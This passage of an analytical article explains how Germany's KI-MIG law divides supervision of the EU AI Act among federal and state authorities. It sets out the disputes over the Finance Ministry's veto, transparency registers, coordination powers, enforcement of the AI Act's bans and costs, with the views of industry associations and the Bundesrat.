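Another rule, which received less attention, creates a clearer conflict of interest. Under §2(7), the Bundesnetzagentur needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can enforce the AI Act against a federal tax authority that uses AI to administer taxes, such as customs duties. The rule does not cover the tax offices that most people deal with, which belong to the states and have other supervisors.

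The agency can investigate, for example, a customs authority's risk-scoring software without asking permission, and it can demand data protected by tax secrecy if it explains why it needs them. If it concludes that the software breaks the AI Act, however, it must seek the ministry's agreement before ordering a correction, and it may set a reasonable deadline. If they have not agreed by then, the whole case passes to the ministry, which also supervises the customs authority, so the ministry can take over a case by withholding its agreement.

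The government based the rule on Article 108 of the German constitution, which protects the federal tax administration's authority over its own affairs. According to the bill's notes, the transfer prevents a disagreement from leaving a breach of EU law in place, and the ministry must then act independently, impartially and without bias, as Article 70 of the AI Act demands. That seems difficult, because the ministry would be judging software used by its own subordinates and perhaps ordered by the ministry itself.

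The constitutional concern may justify consulting the ministry or giving the case to another independent body, but not obviously handing it to the superior of the authority under investigation. Parliament nevertheless extended the requirement to the VBL, the pension institution for public-sector employees. The Bundestag's digital committee explained that the VBL belongs to neither the federal nor the state administration and that the Finance Ministry supervises most of its work.

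### An advisory council and a public register

Critics also wanted people outside the administration to check the supervisors. Sombetzki proposed an AI advisory council modelled on the one that advises Germany's supervisor of digital services. Its members would come from civil society and research and would represent people affected by AI. They could question the authorities and read the final reports from the regulatory sandbox. The council would have a paid secretariat, normally meet in public, commission studies and set its own rules of procedure without a ministry's approval. The Greens included a similar council in their motion.

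The coalition chose regular talks instead. In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag agreed that applying the AI Act needs continuous, independent and transparent input from experts, so the digital committee will meet twice a year with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research. These meetings can put public pressure on the agency, but the participants have no right to documents or answers, and a later committee could drop the meetings without changing the law.

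The KI-MIG requires the coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states appropriately and regularly. According to the bill's notes, the agency has to agree the procedure with the digital ministry and the other ministries concerned. An advisory council with its own rules would have avoided the ministries' influence. The chamber must also report to the Bundestag every year, and its members will largely decide what the report contains. The first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

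AlgorithmWatch wanted a public register in which federal authorities would have had to list their AI systems. Each entry would have explained what problem the system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights and the environment, and who is responsible for it. The digital ministry already runs a "marketplace of AI possibilities" where authorities can present their systems, but participation is voluntary. Sombetzki argued that a voluntary list would always have gaps, and pointed to the Netherlands, which has a national register for its public administration.

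She also had to show that EU law allows a national register alongside the EU's own database. She drew on a 2025 article by Jonas Botta, an administrative law scholar who spoke at the same hearing, on the limits that EU and constitutional law set for such a register. She concluded that a national register was permissible as long as it did not obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties, and that it could even help authorities fulfil them. German constitutional law is more restrictive, since the federal parliament cannot currently create a joint register for the federation and the states.

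Parliament's closed register covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Supervisory authorities can obtain entries that concern their own work. The Bundesnetzagentur may also pass information to the European Commission and other bodies with a role under the AI Act, but to no one else. The AI Act already required a national register for these systems, so the closed one was not a concession to AlgorithmWatch. Secrecy is reasonable here because a public list could help someone plan an attack on a power grid.

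The public will also learn little about the systems that the chamber supervises. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and the authorities designated under Article 74(8) can read. For federal systems in Germany, that authority is the UKIM. A traveller wrongly flagged by border software cannot look the system up and has to rely on the chamber to examine it.

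## The division of responsibilities among many authorities

The traveller's case would reach the chamber only because a federal authority runs the border software. If a city's immigration office used the same program, a state authority would have to examine the case instead. Business associations and the states directed much of their criticism at divisions of responsibility like this one, which occur throughout the KI-MIG.

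### Who supervises what

The table shows how §2 of the law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, divides supervision among the authorities.

| AI system | Authority |
|---|---|
| Everything without a special rule | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The federal or state authority that already inspects the product |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity | BaFin, or another financial supervisor for firms outside BaFin's remit |
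| High-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections | The UKIM chamber, unless a state body runs the system |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities under state law, in practice the media regulators |
| AI that state and municipal bodies use | The authority that each state names |

The AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities, according to the Bundestag's committee report. The true number is probably higher, because a state can have separate bodies for product safety, the media and its own administration.

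The government calls this a hybrid model. In its reply to the Bundesrat, which the Bundestag published, it argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it. On this view, whoever inspects an insulin pump should also inspect the software that sets the dose. The government also argued that companies would continue to deal with the authority they already know.

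The states, which employ many of these inspectors, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to take over the AI part. The AI Act allows a country to choose authorities other than the usual product authorities, and Hamburg objected that the ministry's draft did not use this option and so lacked legal unity from the start. The government's argument is convincing for a pump, where a software fault and a mechanical fault can cause the same injury. But under this arrangement, every product authority now needs someone who understands AI.

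### One supplier, three authorities

Suppose a software company sells a bank one tool that scores loan applicants and another that ranks job applicants. It also sells a state ministry a system that sorts grant applications. BaFin supervises the scoring tool, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the hiring tool, and the state's own authority supervises the grant system. If the company then sells its scoring tool to an online shop, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises that use, because BaFin is responsible only for the financial firms listed in the law.

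BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur share responsibility for supervising AI in banks. BaFin supervises only AI in direct connection with a regulated financial activity. The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct" because banks also use AI for risk management and internal controls, which BaFin already examines. It feared that banks and supervisors would constantly have to ask which authority was responsible for a system.

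The government refused, replying that the AI Act itself requires a direct connection and that BaFin would otherwise have to learn about recruitment, which is far from its core work. It expected most cases to be clear and the authorities to settle the rest quickly. The government is probably right about credit scoring and recruitment, but it did not say who would supervise the risk management systems the Bundesrat mentioned.

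### Bitkom's demands

Pawelczyk (2026), in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, called the states' responsibility for their own AI probably the most critical change in the bill. He feared a patchwork of 16 regimes, each with its own reading of the AI Act. The federal law does not name the state authorities, and states are allowed but not required to appoint a single contact. Bitkom preferred one national solution. Failing that, it wanted a public overview of who is responsible for what, binding coordination and common guidance.

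Bitkom's second concern was parallel orders. Every authority under the law has full enforcement powers, so three of them could each demand documents from the software company in the example, inspect it and order different changes. Pawelczyk asked for a lead authority for companies active in several sectors, and for a formal procedure to settle which authority is responsible before any of them takes enforcement action.

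Bitkom's third demand was that German authorities not interpret the AI Act more strictly than authorities in other member states, a practice critics call gold-plating. The association pointed to data protection, where it believes strict German interpretations have put domestic companies at a disadvantage. It wanted the KI-MIG to commit the authorities to coordinate closely with the rest of the EU.

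The worry about parallel orders is the best founded of the three, because it follows directly from the powers in the law. The worry about 16 different interpretations is a prediction, and it concerns only AI in public bodies. A company that sells recruitment software to private employers deals with the Bundesnetzagentur throughout Germany, except where an employer is a media company or another special case. Gold-plating is the hardest to prevent through legislation, because the Bundestag cannot order a lenient interpretation of the AI Act. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding one, as ZVEI pointed out.

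Despite these objections, Bitkom still considered the model pragmatic overall. On the day the Bundestag passed the law, Bitkom (2026) added that the real test would be applying it uniformly in all 16 states.

### How other associations judged the mixed model

Writing for the KI Bundesverband in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) welcomed the roles of both the Bundesnetzagentur and BaFin. He expected a federal agency with a broad range of tasks to attract AI specialists more easily than a state office could. BaFin already had experience checking AI components in banks' credit risk models.

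He was more sceptical about the media regulators, which in his view had shown little technical knowledge of AI so far and whose resources vary widely between states. He said state supervision also matters to start-ups, because about 400 young companies in Germany sell technology to public bodies and a small firm can hardly afford to meet different requirements for the same product in every state.

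Kilian proposed a more specific remedy than Bitkom did, in which a lead authority, normally the Bundesnetzagentur, would draft a common position on legal questions that arise in every sector. A state authority could depart from this position, but would have to explain its reasons openly and notify the coordination centre. He argued that voluntary coordination among the data protection authorities had often failed to keep their practices consistent.

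eco (2026), the association of the internet industry, welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur's central role but criticised the coordination centre's lack of power to issue instructions. ZVEI, whose members keep their current contacts, was the most satisfied with the mixed model. It also supported the coordination centre, although it too warned against gold-plating and doubted that the many sector authorities would have enough staff in time.

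Public-sector suppliers made the most far-reaching demands. VITAKO's *Position zum „KI-Marktüberwachungs- und -Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz“ (KI-MIG)* (2026), written for the IT providers that serve Germany's municipalities, called for a coordination centre whose interpretation of the rules would bind the states. Small municipalities often lack the staff to assess the rules themselves, and VITAKO feared that people with complaints would be sent back and forth between authorities.

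### Why the coordination centre can only advise

The coordination centre, the KoKIVO, provides experts when another authority asks for help with a complex decision. It also organises cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that concern all sectors. It cannot decide a case for a state authority. The government told the Bundesrat that the constitution's ban on mixed administration (*Mischverwaltung*) rules this out.

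The ban on mixed administration requires the federation and the states to each carry out their own tasks on their own responsibility, so that citizens can tell which government to hold to account. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the ban to job centres that federal and municipal authorities ran together, and parliament had to amend the constitution to keep them.

The government's reading is plausible for the states, but it does not explain all the gaps in the law. BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur are both federal authorities, so the ban does not stop parliament from making one of them the lead authority for a bank's software. Kilian's proposal would probably also be allowed, because the state authority would still make the final decision and only have to give reasons. The final law includes neither solution.

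The lack of binding coordination could, for example, lead up to 16 authorities to examine the same tax software and reach different conclusions. The states' tax administrations develop their programs jointly, with one state building a program that the others also use. The Bundesrat asked for a rule that the authority in the developing state decides for all, as tax law already provides for data protection. The government promised to examine the idea, but the final law does not include the rule.

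The Bundesrat also wanted the KoKIVO to study whether such a "one checks for all" rule could apply to AI supervision generally. The government refused, partly because the centre would be evaluating a system it belongs to. The government added that whether the states could bind each other in this way was mainly a matter of their own law, and that it had not finished examining the question.

### The Bundesrat's treaty proposal

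In December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to pool the enforcement of complex EU rules, including the AI Act. The Bundesrat therefore proposed a clause that would let one or more states transfer their supervision by treaty to the Bundesnetzagentur or another federal authority. The government replied only that it was examining the proposal. The final law has no such clause.

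A complete transfer of powers to the federal authority would avoid shared responsibility, but it could still be unconstitutional, because the Constitutional Court does not allow the federation and the states to trade their powers simply by agreement. The government had serious constitutional doubts about a federal agency supervising state bodies. The Bundesrat seems to have recognised the problem, because it also suggested amending the constitution.

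A safer option is for the states to set up a joint authority by a treaty among themselves. They already run a joint gambling regulator this way, and the KI-MIG lets each state choose its AI authority. The states could therefore remove much of the patchwork themselves, although they blame the federal law for it.

They had also asked for a year to prepare before their new duty applied. The government rejected this because the Bundesnetzagentur would have been responsible for state bodies during that year, which the government considered unconstitutional even temporarily. An attempt to send the law to the mediation committee, where the Bundestag and Bundesrat negotiate compromises, failed in July 2026 (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*).

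The states have been responsible for supervising their own AI since 29 July 2026. §2 sets no deadline for naming the authorities, and it is unclear how many of the 16 states have done so. If a state has no authority ready, the Bundesnetzagentur may have nowhere to forward a complaint about a city office.

### Who enforces the bans

The states also did not want their product inspectors to enforce the AI Act's bans. The Bundesrat argued that the AI Act assigns only high-risk systems and related products to the existing product authorities, and that the German bill went further than necessary. State inspectors would need more expertise to judge prohibited practices. The Bundesrat asked the government to consider giving all supervision of the bans to the Bundesnetzagentur.

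The government refused, arguing that each sector should have one authority. It wanted the same office to check whether a product complies with the rules on banned practices, high-risk AI and transparency, so that a company does not have to deal with two authorities. It cited the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices to support this, and added that a product authority is responsible only for AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one.

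A talking toy illustrates the disagreement. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability to influence their behaviour in harmful ways, so an inspector who normally checks toys for toxic paint and loose parts may now have to decide whether a toy's conversations break this rule. Dealing with one authority is simpler for the manufacturer. But the bans use broad terms and carry the highest fines, so it would do more damage if authorities interpreted them differently than if they did so with the Act's other rules. The Bundesrat had the stronger case here, although the question is likely to arise for few products.

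### The dispute over 33.1 million euros

The government estimated that the law would cost the states and municipalities 33.099 million euros a year. The Bundesrat called the figures unreliable. It said that officials had surveyed the states in October 2025 and January 2026 with deadlines too short for a proper estimate, and that nobody yet knew how the inspections would work in practice.

The Bundesrat particularly objected to the estimate of 28,000 euros in one-off costs for all states and municipalities. That comes to 1,750 euros per state, while the bill gave the Bundesnetzagentur three million euros for its start-up. The Bundesrat expected considerable costs for staff, computer systems and record-keeping.

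The government saw no reason to change its figures, which it had extrapolated from the answers of states that accounted for 76.5 percent of all state market surveillance. This method is reasonable for product inspections, which the states already carry out, but it is a poor guide to the cost of supervising AI in ministries, schools and police forces, because no state had done that before.

The Bundesrat also wanted the federal government to pay, on the principle that whoever causes a cost should bear it. The government replied that the states normally carry out EU law as their own task, and that under Article 104a of the constitution each level pays for its own tasks. The government has the better legal argument. But the states had asked the federal level to take over much of this work, so they now have to pay for a division of responsibilities they opposed.

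### The overlap with data protection

The data protection authority also supervises the recruitment tool in the example. It checks whether the bank may use applicants' data in this way, while the Bundesnetzagentur checks whether the tool complies with the AI Act. The AI Act does not change the data protection authorities' powers, so a single defect, such as training data that wrongly includes applicants' health records, could lead to two investigations.

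The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), Specht-Riemenschneider, set out the legal consequences in her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She relied on a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about Meta and the German competition authority, under which an authority that must consider data protection law in a case has to consult the responsible data protection authority. If in doubt, it must find out whether it has to wait for that authority's decision.

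Specht-Riemenschneider found the bill's duty to involve the data protection authorities too vague. She proposed that these authorities write binding guidelines for simple cases and take part directly in complex ones. She also wanted the law to confirm that they interpret the AI Act's rule on when developers may process sensitive personal data.

The Greens included both requests in their June motion. The digital committee rejected the motion and left the bill's rule on cooperation unchanged. The guidelines could have spared companies contradictory decisions. However, guidelines that let a federal commissioner bind state inspectors might have met the same constitutional objection as a more powerful KoKIVO. The data protection authorities would also have had to agree among themselves first.

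### What parliament added

The Bundestag responded to the criticism by adding more coordination but no binding powers. The Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026) contains the wording of the changes.

| Addition | What it does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal-state committee on AI | Lets authorities discuss real cases and seek a common approach | The exchange is not binding |
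| Inspection guidance and training | Lets the KoKIVO act on its own initiative | Authorities may ignore the guidance |
| Published contact details | Shows companies which authority to approach | A state must first name its authority |
| Evaluations after 18 months and three years | Require the government to report to the Bundestag | The government assesses its own model |

The SPD said that the federal-state committee was a response to problems that authorities and companies found when they tested the law in a practical exercise. The Bundestag assumes in its notes that the KoKIVO will set up the committee, but under §5 it only "may" do so. eco doubted that the committee would ensure a uniform interpretation, because it creates no binding cooperation.

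The contact details come closest to meeting one of Bitkom's demands. In its notes, the Bundestag suggests that the Bundesnetzagentur could present them as a chart of responsibilities, much like the overview Bitkom had requested. The law also lets the states name a single contact for media supervision, as they already could for AI in public bodies.

The government had planned a full evaluation within three years. Parliament wrote this into the law and added an earlier one after 18 months. The first evaluation will show whether the authorities are working together, but it comes too soon to show how differently they apply the high-risk duties. The second, due by July 2029, must take account of the authorities' resources and their cooperation with the KoKIVO, as well as the views of companies, consumer groups and other civil society organisations.

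eco wants the evaluations to lead to a stronger KoKIVO where necessary. The Bundestag can give it binding powers over other federal authorities by ordinary law. If the government's reading of the constitution is right, binding powers over the states would require a constitutional amendment.
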